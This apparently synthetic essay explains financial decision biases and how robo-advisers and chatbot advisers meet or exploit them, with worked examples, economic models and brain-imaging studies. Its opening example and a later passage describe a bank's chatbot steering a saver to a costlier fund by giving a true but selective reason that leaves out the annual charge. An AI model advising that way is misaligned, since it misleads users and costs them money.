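# How Biases in Financial Decision-Making Shape What Consumers Do with Automated Advice

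## Financial biases and automated advisers: the background

People who manage their own money act against their own interests in recurring ways. They hold on to losing shares, leave savings where they first put them and overlook fees. Economists and psychologists call such a pattern a bias, meaning a systematic departure from the choice a person would make if informed, attentive and consistent. More and more of these people now use automated advisers, meaning any software that gives consumers financial recommendations.

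Suppose a saver has 10,000 euros to invest for twenty years. The saver's bank offers two funds that track the same share index, so before fees they grow identically. Fund A charges 1.5% of the money on entry and 0.1% of the balance each year. Fund B has no entry charge and takes 0.5% of the balance each year. When the saver asks which one to pick, the chatbot in the bank's app recommends fund B because it costs nothing to join.

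The reason is true, but the recommendation is bad. After twenty years, fund A leaves the saver with 0.985 × 0.999²⁰, or about 96.5%, of what the index alone would have produced, while fund B leaves 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%. Neither figure depends on how the index performs, so for this saver fund B is a dominated option, meaning that it leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome. If the index turns 10,000 euros into 26,500, choosing fund B costs the saver about 1,600 euros.

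The fees in this example are invented, but *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants faced a choice with the same structure. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), each fund was cheaper on one of two fees, and one fund was always cheaper overall.

### Robo-advisers and chatbot advisers

The older type of automated adviser is the robo-adviser, which uses fixed rules to turn a client's answers into a portfolio and often manages it afterward. Firms such as Betterment and Wealthfront brought it to the US market between about 2008 and 2012. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe a process that is much the same across companies. The client fills in a questionnaire about finances, goals, time horizon and appetite for risk. An algorithm assigns the client to a risk category,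 and each category has a model portfolio of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares and mostly track an index). The software then invests new contributions and rebalances, buying and selling to restore the target mix after prices move. On some US platforms it also sells holdings at a loss to cut the client's tax bill.

Fixed rules make the service cheap and consistent, but also narrow. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) describes it as limited to asset allocation, tax optimisation and rebalancing.

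A chatbot adviser is an automated adviser built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that composes its replies piece by piece. It makes recommendations in conversation and leaves the user to act on them. It has no set questionnaire and will respond to any question about money, from a gym subscription to a pension. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that reads a US user's linked bank and investment accounts in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). It can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change anything in the accounts.

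Who carries out the advice matters because most people do nothing most of the time. A robo-adviser keeps an inactive client in the recommended portfolio, whereas a chatbot's advice changes nothing unless the user acts on it. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports a ten-week investment experiment in which some participants received only advice, while for others the robo-adviser carried it out unless they stepped in.

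The distinction between the two types may not last. OpenAI wants ChatGPT users to be able to get a credit card recommendation and apply for the card without leaving the chat.

The law also treats the two types differently. In the United States, robo-advisers must comply with the securities laws that apply to registered investment advisers. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, though a tool set up to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Many users do not know this. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 in July 2026 for *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. All of them owned investments or were considering them, and 44% believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

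### How many people use AI for money questions

In spring 2026 the polling firm Gallup asked US adults where they had sought financial guidance over the past year. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three-quarters had sought some, and that 18% of those had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, or roughly one US adult in seven. Among Gen Z adults and millennials the figure was about one in four, and among baby boomers 7%. Only 3% of all adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money, far fewer than had used it for guidance.

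The British figure is similar. In April 2026 the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, and 16% were using AI to help with their personal finances. Of these, 72% had it summarise or explain information, and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do. So most of this group already use AI as an adviser. OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about money each month, but that count includes anyone who asks for help with a budget.

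### Where the study of financial biases came from

Writers described investors' mistakes long before anyone measured them. Charles Mackay published a history of financial manias in 1841, and G. C. Selden's *Psychology of the Stock Market* followed in 1912. Academic finance in the second half of the twentieth century, by contrast, assumed that prices reflect all public information, as if traders were informed and rational.

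Behavioural finance, the study of how psychology shapes what investors do, developed in opposition to that assumption. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which holds that people facing risky choices judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman drew on it in 1985 to explain why investors sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

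Neurofinance came later, mostly after 2000. Its researchers record brain activity, and sometimes bodily signals such as heart rate, while people make financial choices, to find the processes behind the patterns.

Critics have long objected that behavioural finance is more a list of anomalies than a theory, and that individual errors cancel out in the market price. They may be right about prices, but the saver in fund B is still 1,600 euros worse off, even if someone else made the opposite mistake.

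### The main biases

Two of the biases concern gains and losses. Loss aversion means weighting a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so a loss-averse person is more upset by losing a 50-euro note than pleased by finding one. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. For example, someone who needs cash for a new boiler might sell a share that has risen and hold one that has fallen "until it comes back", although the price they paid doesn't affect how either share will perform.

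Present bias and inertia both cause delay, but for different reasons. Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, which leads people to reverse their plans to save or repay. A cardholder plans to clear a debt out of next month's salary, then puts it off for another month when the salary arrives. Inertia is leaving an arrangement as it is even when changing it would be easy and worthwhile, as when a saver never gets round to planning a move from an account whose introductory rate ended four years ago.

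Inattention to fees means ignoring costs when making a decision because they look minor or appear in the small print. Many people who know the price of milk could not name the annual charge on their pension. Trend chasing means buying something that has recently risen in price, expecting it to keep rising, as when someone buys a cryptocurrency after a year of headlines about it.

*Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) reports an experiment in which people divided 10,000 dollars among four funds. All four tracked the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so the best choice was the cheapest fund. Even when the researchers made the fees prominent, over 80% of participants did not put all their money in it. Participants gave a lot of weight to the funds' past returns, which were irrelevant to the choice.

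Anchoring is the influence of a number someone has already seen on a later judgement. A price tag reading "was 900, now 600" makes 600 look cheap, whatever the item is worth. Framing is choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, "0.5% a year" and "1,600 euros by the time you retire" can describe the same charge. Overconfidence is overrating one's own knowledge or skill. An amateur who picks three good shares in a rising market might credit talent and start trading every week, paying costs each time.

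Some financial choices that look biased are sensible. One saver may keep 10,000 euros in cash because the roof needs replacing in spring, while another keeps the same amount because they are too afraid of losses to invest. Their bank statements would look the same, so an automated adviser that uses only account data cannot tell them apart.

### Where bias enters automated advice

Bias can get in through what the adviser asks, what it recommends, how it displays the options, and how the user responds.

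The chatbot in the opening case never asked how long the saver meant to stay invested. The choice of fund depends on the answer, because fund B is cheaper for anyone who leaves within three years. In its *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells investors to check whether the questionnaire covers things like high-interest card debt, because a recommendation can only draw on the information the adviser requests and receives. Even the answers an adviser receives may go unused. Gamba and colleagues review audits of commercial platforms that found questions whose answers had no observable effect on the client's risk category.

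With a chatbot, the user starts the conversation, so the user's wording partly replaces the questionnaire. "The way you write the questions matters a ton," the researcher de Silva told the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Even when a user gives a full profile, most of it may have little effect on the advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and then worked out which details drove the portfolios. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Someone who answers that question during a bad week for the markets is therefore likely to get an overly cautious portfolio.

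Bias in an automated adviser's recommendations has two quite different causes, and the user usually cannot tell which is at work. The first is the material the adviser learned from. A model trained on what people write about investing may well repeat investors' habits, even if nobody intended it to. In an audit that the University of St. Gallen summarises, chatbots often suggested companies whose shares had recently seen heavy trading, and their portfolios cost more in fees than the benchmark. The second cause is the provider's financial interest. Gamba and colleagues note that many robo-advisers, particularly those tied to large financial institutions, earn revenue from affiliated funds and from moving clients' spare cash into accounts that pay below-market interest. A bank's chatbot that favours a particular fund could be repeating a common misjudgement about entry charges or following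 the bank's instructions.

The way an adviser orders, words, groups and preselects options is called choice architecture. Its strongest tool is often the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Gamba and colleagues cite a study of a robo-adviser whose default put 50% of the money in shares. Investors who had previously held only shares stayed at 50%, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. One mix is unlikely to have suited both groups. A chatbot has fewer buttons to preselect, but the order in which it names funds and whether it gives charges as a percentage or in euros are also choice architecture.

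The user's response can stop good advice from helping or bad advice from doing harm. In the FCA's April survey, between 14% and 25% of those who had used AI while shopping for a financial product followed its suggestion, depending on the product, and between 62% and 80% compared it with other information. These figures are self-reported and come from small groups, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The user's biases also affect the response. A saver who dislikes paying anything up front will find "no entry charge" convincing, while one who is correctly advised to choose fund A may leave the form half-finished for a year.

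### Nudge, persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Nudging, persuasion, manipulation and exploitation of a bias are all ways of influencing a choice. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that makes people more likely to choose one option, without removing any options or changing prices. Persuasion uses reasons and evidence, while manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Exploiting a bias means arranging a choice so that a person's bias benefits the provider at that person's expense.

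Preselecting fund A in the bank's app would be a nudge. Showing the saver the twenty-year cost of both funds would be persuasion. Putting a countdown clock beside fund B when there is no deadline would be manipulation. Preselecting fund B because the bank earns more from it and knows that few customers change a default would be exploitation.

Software can preselect fund A or fund B in the same way, and both defaults work through the same customer inertia. They differ in who gains, so telling a helpful default from an exploitative one requires knowing the fees and what the customer needs, not just looking at the screen.

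Economists also use "persuasion" more loosely, for any communication that shifts a choice, and Greubel and colleagues apply it to a chatbot that promotes the worse fund. The looser usage reflects the difficulty of separating persuasion from manipulation. When the bank's chatbot tells the saver "It costs nothing to join", it gives a true reason, so it has persuaded the saver in the ordinary sense of the word. But it has left out the annual charge, the one fact that would have changed the saver's mind. Whether a true but selective reason counts as persuasion or manipulation depends on whether the saver could reasonably have been expected to look for the missing information.

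## What theory predicts about biased choices and the advisers who meet them

How a bias works determines whether an adviser can correct it or profit from it. Economists have expressed several of the main biases as formulas that predict when a person will refuse a good investment, break a savings plan or pay a hidden fee.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

The best-known formula comes from the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. It assigns a value v to a change in money x, measured from a reference point such as the price a person paid:

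v(x) = xᵅ for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵝ for a loss (x < 0)

The reference point determines what counts as a gain. A share now worth 90 euros is a gain of 10 to someone who paid 80 and a loss of 10 to someone who paid 100. The exponents α and β control how quickly the effect of each additional euro shrinks as gains and losses grow. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both at 0.88, so a gain of 200 euros feels about 1.84 times as good as a gain of 100.

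The multiplier λ is the coefficient of loss aversion. When λ is 1, gains and losses of the same size count equally. A person with λ above 1 is loss averse, and one with λ below 1 is loss tolerant, meaning that gains weigh more with them than losses of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. With their estimates, a gain of 200 euros has a value of about 106 and a loss of 100 euros about −129, so the smaller loss outweighs the larger gain.

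The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate rare events. On the 1992 estimates, people treat a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5%, which helps explain why they buy lottery tickets. The investment examples below use plain probabilities because their results depend mostly on loss aversion.

### Why frequent checking makes shares look bad

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. The colleague refused, because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but was happy to take 100 such bets. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, showed how one person could sensibly give both answers. They simplified the value function so that gains count at face value and losses count 2.5 times. Played once, the bet is worth

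½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = 100 − 125 = −25.

Two plays together give one chance in four of winning 400, one in two of winning 100, and one in four of losing 200. Judged as a single result, they are worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = 100 + 50 − 125 = +25.

The second play doubles the average profit from 50 dollars to 100. The average loss stays at 50 dollars, because half the time a win on one play cancels a loss on the other. The second play helps only if the colleague doesn't watch the plays one by one, because someone who judges each play as it happens gives each a value of −25.

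Samuelson thought the colleague was irrational, and proved it within expected utility theory. In this standard account, people rank gambles by the average value they place on their resulting total wealth. Someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to cannot consistently accept the series.

Holding shares is like making a long series of such bets. Benartzi and Thaler consider shares that return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20 percentage points, and a safe asset that always pays 1%. The table applies the 2.5 weighting to these two assets, assuming bell-shaped returns and ignoring compounding. Values are percentages of the sum invested.

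| How often the investor judges the result | Value of the shares | Value of the safe asset |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | −2.6 | 0.25 |
| Every year | 1.1 | 1 |
| Every two years | 8.4 | 2 |

The shares are the same in every row. An investor who judges them each quarter prefers the safe asset, one who judges them each year barely prefers the shares, and one who judges them every two years strongly prefers the shares. This effect, called myopic loss aversion, depends on how often people evaluate their investments, which can differ greatly from how long they plan to invest. Someone saving for a pension thirty years away may still experience each quarterly statement as a gain or a loss.

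Benartzi and Thaler then used the full 1992 formula and US returns from 1926 to 1990 to calculate how often investors would have to evaluate their results to be indifferent between shares and bonds. Their best estimate was every 11 to 12 months. An investor who evaluates once a year would put about half the money in shares, which was also the most common split in TIAA-CREF, the large pension plan for US university staff. Benartzi and Thaler also calculated that such investors would demand an extra return of 6.5 percentage points a year to hold shares, while investors who evaluated only every twenty years would accept 1.4. On these figures, evaluating every year costs a twenty-year investor 5.1 points a year.

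Benartzi and Thaler accept that a good fit does not prove the cause. A long horizon also does not by itself make a cautious portfolio an error. Samuelson and Robert Merton showed in 1969 that if returns are unpredictable from one year to the next, then under a wide range of ordinary preferences, investors should hold the same mix of assets at 35 as at 64.

Benartzi and Thaler regard loss aversion as fixed but think how often people check their investments can change. Automated advisers influence how often they check. A robo-adviser sets the schedule for statements, and a chatbot linked to a brokerage account gives the current balance whenever the investor asks. Experimenters have tested the effect of checking frequency by varying how often investors see their returns.

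### Present bias and plans that reverse

The standard model of present bias, which the economist David Laibson brought into wide use in 1997, has two discount factors, β and δ. If u₀ is a person's satisfaction now, u₁ next period and so on, the value they place on the whole stream today is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary patience, reducing value by the same proportion for each period of delay. On its own, it never makes a person go back on a plan. The factor β, which is below 1 for someone with present bias, further reduces the value of everything in the future.

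Suppose the cardholder who keeps putting off a debt has β = 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Giving up 100 euros of spending next month to pay off debt would save 120 euros in repayments the year after. Today both sums lie in the future, so the plan is worth 0.7 × 120 − 0.7 × 100 = +14, and the cardholder decides to repay. When the salary arrives, the 100 euros is available immediately, so repaying is worth 0.7 × 120 − 100 = −16. The cardholder spends the money, even though no new information has arrived and the interest rate has not changed.

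Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) distinguished sophisticated people, who foresee this reversal, from naive people, who expect to keep to the plan. Naivety can turn a short delay into an endless one. Suppose that switching to a better savings account takes an evening of effort, which the saver values at 30 euros, and earns 7 euros more each month. Tonight the effort feels like 30 euros, but put off until next month it feels like 21 (0.7 × 30), so waiting seems to save 9 euros. The month of extra interest lost by waiting feels like 4.90 euros (0.7 × 7). A naive saver therefore waits, intending to switch next month, but then faces the same trade-off and waits again.

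When a chatbot recommends a better account but leaves the form to the saver, the saver can put it off month after month. A sophisticated saver, who foresees this delay, would arrange an automatic transfer in advance or choose a robo-adviser that invests each contribution without asking again. A naive saver, who doesn't foresee it, sees no need for either and may sincerely tell an adviser they will save far more each month than they end up saving.

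### Why people sell winners

Prospect theory seems at first to explain the disposition effect. Because α and β are below 1, it predicts that people will be cautious when they are ahead and take risks when they are behind. Someone who is 20 euros up on a share would rather sell it than gamble on being 10 or 30 up, while someone who is 20 euros down would rather hold it and gamble on being 10 or 30 down.

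Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong (2009) found that prospect theory often fails to explain the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares and keep losing ones. In their model, investors who judge their trading profits once a year often keep the winners instead. Loss-averse investors buy only shares with good prospects, and once a share has risen, the gain cushions them against later losses, which makes further risk easier to bear. The disposition effect appeared more reliably when investors cared about gains and losses at the moment of sale.

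Realisation utility is the burst of pleasure investors feel when they sell at a gain, or of pain when they sell at a loss, with little or no feeling while the price moves. Combined with impatience, it gives them a reason to sell winners and hold on to losers. Suppose an investor who needs cash owns two shares with identical prospects, both bought for 100 euros and now worth 120 and 80. Selling the winner brings immediate pleasure from a 20-euro gain. Selling the loser brings immediate pain, which feels smaller if put off for a year. The investor therefore sells the winner without holding any view about where either price is heading. Researchers have since looked for the burst of pleasure in brain scans.

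Selling winning investments and holding on to losing ones costs investors money wherever they pay tax on gains and can deduct losses, because they pay the tax sooner and leave the deduction unused. A robo-adviser that sells losing holdings to cut the client's tax bill does the opposite.

A rival explanation is that investors expect fallen shares to recover. The two explanations call for different advice. An adviser can correct a false belief with evidence about returns, but that evidence will not stop a sale from feeling good or bad.

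### How strong is loss aversion?

Samuelson's bet offers a gain twice the size of the loss, so under the simplified formula a person refuses it only if λ is above 2. The evidence for the familiar estimate of 2.25 is weak. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in a working paper that this figure is the median for 25 graduate students who made hypothetical choices.

The published version of that work, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), pools 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean coefficient is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. A person with exactly the mean coefficient would narrowly accept Samuelson's bet. The estimate depends on how researchers combine the studies. The raw median in the 2021 version was lower, at 1.69, because a few very large estimates pull the mean up. Brown and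 colleagues also describe a smaller analysis in which another team fitted one common model to the original data from 17 articles and got 1.31.

The marketing scholars Gal and Rucker (2017) went further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, concluding from their review that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. Gal also argued in Scientific American, in *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, that price increases influence shoppers no more than price cuts do. Gal and Rucker attribute much apparent loss aversion to a preference for leaving things as they are, so a person who turns down a bet may simply prefer to do nothing.

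If inertia is why a client has never chosen shares, the client will keep them when an adviser's app preselects them, but if loss aversion is the reason, the client will make the effort to switch out of them.

Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their broader message worthwhile. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, responded to them with data from 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. People at every level of knowledge and experience were loss averse on average, though older people were more loss averse and knowledgeable people less. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy, but not about comfort.

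Part of the evidence comes from a test that gave people more chances to show loss aversion than loss tolerance. In the first of the five samples, 360 car buyers accepted or refused coin flips that would win them 6 euros or lose them between 2 and 7. The loss was larger than the gain only in the 7-euro flip, so only that flip could reveal loss tolerance. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, cite psychology experiments in which unequal ranges of gains and losses inflated measured loss aversion.

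Chapman and colleagues used balanced questions and real payments in three surveys representative of the US population, with a total of 3,000 participants. About half were loss tolerant. In one survey, 60% accepted an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 12, which loses a dollar on average, compared with 28% of a student sample. Economists who forecast the result expected 30% in both groups. Most participants were still cautious about gambles that involved no loss.

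These results conflict less with the meta-analysis than they might seem to. Nearly half of the studies that Brown and colleagues pooled used university participants, and Chapman and colleagues found loss aversion more common among people with high cognitive ability. Many people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and a large minority or perhaps half of the public weigh gains more heavily.

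An adviser that assumes every client is loss averse will therefore misjudge many of them, and may try to protect the wrong ones. Loss-tolerant people in the surveys were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a financial shock, and they had fewer financial assets. Fear of losses can keep people out of shares, but it also protects them from bad bets. Chapman and colleagues note that sellers can more easily exploit over-optimism in people who lack this fear.

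### Why competition can leave the trap in place

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006) built a model of add-on prices, such as the price of printer ink or bank penalty fees. In their model, when a bank hides its fees, a rival has no reason to try to win its customers with an honest price, even though such a price should be able to attract them.

Suppose a current account costs a bank 50 euros a year to run. Banks advertise it as free and collect 100 euros a year in overdraft fees from each customer who overdraws. Half of the customers are naive, so they ignore the fees when choosing a bank and then pay them. The others are sophisticated and avoid the fees by keeping spare money in the account, an inconvenience they would pay 10 euros to avoid. The bank collects 50 euros per customer on average and breaks even.

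Now a rival launches an account with no hidden fees for 50 euros a year and explains to everyone how the free accounts work. Sophisticated customers keep their free accounts, because the 10-euro nuisance of avoiding the fees is less than the 50 euros the rival charges. The naive customers, now informed, also keep their free accounts but stop paying the fees, so the rival has paid for a campaign that wins no customers. With these figures, hidden fees survive as long as more than one customer in ten is naive, because the fees then subsidise the account by more than the nuisance of avoiding them.

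Competition pushes the banks' overall profit to zero here by transferring money from naive customers to sophisticated ones. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka (2017) showed how banks can still make a profit despite competition. Banks can't easily advertise a price below zero, since people would open accounts just to collect the payment. If eight customers in ten are naive, fees bring in an average of 80 euros per customer, and each customer costs the bank 50 euros. The advertised price would have to fall to −30 euros to eliminate the profit, but it stops at zero, so the bank keeps 30 euros per customer.

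The same three economists found that bad products are the most dependable source of this profit. When a product is worth having and enough firms sell it, some firm gains by revealing the hidden price, and the profit disappears. But a firm has no such incentive if customers would abandon the product once they knew the price. A cheap index fund can therefore protect the profit on an expensive fund. It draws away the sophisticated investors, and the expensive fund's seller has reason to keep the rest uninformed because they would leave too.

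Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) had already applied similar reasoning to loans for people with present bias. In their model, competing lenders offer cheap terms to borrowers who repay on schedule and charge large penalties for delay. Naive borrowers choose the loan for its cheap terms, then delay and pay the penalties. Even a borrower who is only slightly naive can lose a lot, because the lender designs the contract to exploit the difference between how the borrower expects to repay and how they will. Banning large penalties for small delays can leave borrowers better off.

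These models show that exploitation can survive competition, but they don't estimate how often it does. They also show that sellers often have no motive to inform customers, and neither do advisers that earn commission from sellers. An adviser paid only by the user doesn't have this conflict of interest.

Even a loyal adviser can have mixed effects in the bank example. If it explains the fees to so many people that fewer than one in ten remain naive, the "free" account can no longer compete with the honest one. If it only warns its users before they go overdrawn, it cuts their nuisance of avoiding an overdraft from 10 euros to perhaps 1. Hidden fees then survive with as few as one naive customer in a hundred, and people without the adviser keep paying them.

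### Mistake or preference?

The saver with the two index funds was an easy case because fund B was a dominated option, but most advice is harder. Suppose a client with thirty years to invest keeps 80% of the money in cash and says that market falls are unbearable. If the distress is real and lasting, accepting lower expected returns to avoid it is reasonable. If it comes from checking the balance every morning or misjudging how often markets recover, an adviser that simply follows the client's wishes helps make the mistake permanent.

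Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, distinguish between the direct effect of changing a reference point, on how people feel about the same outcome, and the behavioural effect, on what they choose. In their analysis, which effect matters for welfare depends on whether the reference point reflects a genuine preference or a bias. Suppose an app stops showing the price a client paid for a share. If the pain of selling at a loss is part of the client's welfare, the change helps by sparing them that pain. If the pain reflects a bias, the change helps only if the client then makes better selling decisions.

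Reck and Seibold applied their theory to German workers' retirement decisions and found that a small rise in the normal retirement age improved welfare, while paying people to retire later had an ambiguous effect. An adviser may sometimes find a step that helps on either reading. In an earlier draft, Reck and Seibold (2021) concluded that lowering a reference point generally makes people better off if there are no other biases or effects on third parties. By that reasoning, an app that measures a portfolio against its all-time high makes its users worse off, because it turns ordinary fluctuations into losses.

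Behavioural welfare economists have proposed several other tests. The test in Bernheim and Rangel (2009) relies on choices alone. It first excludes choices made under a demonstrable misunderstanding, then ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when both are available. This avoids guessing at anyone's true feelings, but it gives no ranking in many cases that matter. Samuelson's colleague refused one bet but accepted a hundred, and if the colleague understood both choices, the test cannot determine which one to trust.

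For present bias, many economists judge the outcome by the person's long-run plan, as if β were 1. On this view, the cardholder should repay because they wanted to at every moment except when they had the money. The objection is that the wish to spend the salary is as much the cardholder's own as the earlier plan to save it, and the plan can be too strict.

Another approach compares a person's choice with what informed people choose. For loss aversion, the results conflict. Mrkva and colleagues found less loss aversion among people who knew more about what they were choosing, which suggests that some of it is a mistake. Chapman and colleagues found more of it among people with high cognitive ability, which suggests the opposite. Both findings are correlations, and neither group perfectly represents an informed version of the client.

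Colin Camerer and colleagues (2003) proposed asymmetric paternalism, which favors measures that greatly help people who are making a mistake and do almost no harm to those who aren't. An adviser could show a cautious client how often shares have lost money over one year and over twenty, then accept whatever the client decides. Moving the client into shares without asking would not meet this standard, because a client who wants to hold cash might not notice the change until share prices had fallen sharply.

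Respecting a preference also requires measuring it, which is hard to do reliably. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the other parameters in prospect theory. The method used to elicit people's preferences was the best single predictor of the estimates. For example, people's value functions looked less sharply curved when they worked down a list of choices than when they picked between two gambles. The studies differed in other ways too, so the method may not be the cause. But an adviser that relies on one questionnaire score may be measuring the effect of the questionnaire as well as the client's attitude to risk.

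The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers see biases where none exist, because they mistake random error for systematic error, or an intelligent inference for a failure of logic. His review of the literature found little evidence that the supposed biases harm people's health, wealth or happiness.

The alternative is ecological rationality, the study of which simple rules succeed in which environments. In one example from the *Behavioral Economics Guide 2016*, backing the tennis player whose name one recognises predicted Wimbledon results at least as well as the official rankings and the experts' seedings. In finance, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared equal division among the available assets with 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of data and found that none was consistently better. An adviser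 that treated a client's equal split as a mistake and replaced it with an optimised portfolio could easily leave the client worse off.

Gigerenzer's objection is strongest when the future is uncertain and nobody knows the best portfolio, and much weaker when one option is dominated by another. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, splitting money equally among the four S&P 500 funds meant paying higher fees for nothing. The objection also works best when nobody has designed the environment to defeat the rule. A bank can fill its menu with expensive copies of one fund, and customers who divide their money equally will then buy them.

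## Brain imaging of financial choice and advice-taking

It is often unclear from a client's choices why they made them, such as whether they keep money in cash out of fear or inertia. Neurofinance researchers have tried to separate such causes by scanning people's brains while they make financial choices or, in some studies, take advice.

### What a scanner measures

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons in one part of the brain work harder, more oxygen-rich blood flows there, and the scanner detects the change a few seconds later. The image divides the brain into cubes about 3 or 4 millimetres across, each holding hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The signal usually changes by around 1% or less, so researchers repeat each kind of choice many times. They then test whether the signal in each cube differs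 between two kinds of trial or rises with some quantity, such as the size of a possible loss.

When researchers report that a brain region "tracks value", they mean that its signal rises and falls with value. A person might still make the same choice without that region.

### Brain activity before a risky choice

Kuhnen and Knutson (2005), in *The Neural Basis of Financial Risk-Taking*, scanned 19 doctoral students as they repeatedly chose between two shares and a bond. The bond always paid 1 dollar. One share gained 10 dollars half the time and lost 10 a quarter of the time, for an average of +2.50. The other had the opposite odds and averaged −2.50. Participants had to work out from the payouts which share was better.

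Let u be the probability that the better-looking share is really the bad one. That share then pays, on average,

2.5(1 − u) − 2.5u = 2.5 − 5u dollars,

which beats the bond only when u is below 0.3. Kuhnen and Knutson called it a risk-seeking mistake to choose a share above that threshold and a risk-aversion mistake to choose the bond below it.

The nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to expected rewards, was more active before participants switched from the bond to a share. The anterior insula, a region often active during pain and anxiety, was more active before they switched from a share to the bond. Both patterns also appeared before mistakes. Kuhnen and Knutson took this as a sign that excitement and anxiety push people toward different errors, though they left open whether the activity came before the decision or reflected one already made.

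Adding the brain data raised the share of variation that the statistical model explained by only one percentage point, to between a fifth and a third. What participants had already seen and earned accounted for almost all of the explained variation.

Calling a choice a "mistake" also assumes that people should care only about the average payout. When u is 0.25, the share pays 1.25 dollars on average but has nearly a one-in-three chance of losing 10 dollars. By this standard, someone who prefers the sure dollar has made a mistake. The standard was reasonable in the scanner, where participants received only a tenth of their earnings, but it would be a poor one for a client's life savings.

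The broad pattern has held up across studies. In *Toward an Affective Neuroscience Account of Financial Risk Taking*, Wu, Sacchet and Knutson (2012) pooled earlier experiments and found that options with a higher average payout most reliably activated the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, while options with more variable payouts activated the anterior insula.

Part of this pattern also appears in real trading. Raggetti, Ceravolo and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Correlates of Direct Access Trading in a Real Stock Market*, scanned 20 male professional traders while they traded their own money on the Italian market. The accumbens was active before their decisions, as were regions at the front of the brain involved in deliberate control. Traders who described themselves as very self-confident showed little or no activity in one of those control regions. Each trader chose his own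 security and trades, so the study could not separate the effect of confidence from that of the trades.

Studies that intervene in the brain provide stronger evidence of cause. *Dynamic risk control by human nucleus accumbens* reports that electrical stimulation of the accumbens made people more risk-seeking, although most could not tell when the current was on. According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, patients with insula damage bet more than healthy people, even when the odds were against them. Both results fit Kuhnen and Knutson's account.

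### Loss aversion in the scanner

People might weigh losses more heavily than gains because losses trigger fear, or because a single brain system gives losses more weight. Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations in *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*. Their 16 participants accepted or refused 256 even-chance gambles, with possible gains of 10 to 40 dollars and possible losses of 5 to 20 dollars. The median coefficient of loss aversion was 1.93, meaning that the typical participant weighed losses nearly twice as heavily as gains.

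The striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, became more active as the possible gain grew and less active as the possible loss grew. No region became more active as the possible loss grew, though regions associated with fear, such as the amygdala, should have if fear were responsible for loss aversion. In 14 of the 16 participants, activity in the striatum fell faster per dollar of loss than it rose per dollar of gain. Participants with a larger gap between these two rates tended to be more loss averse in their choices.

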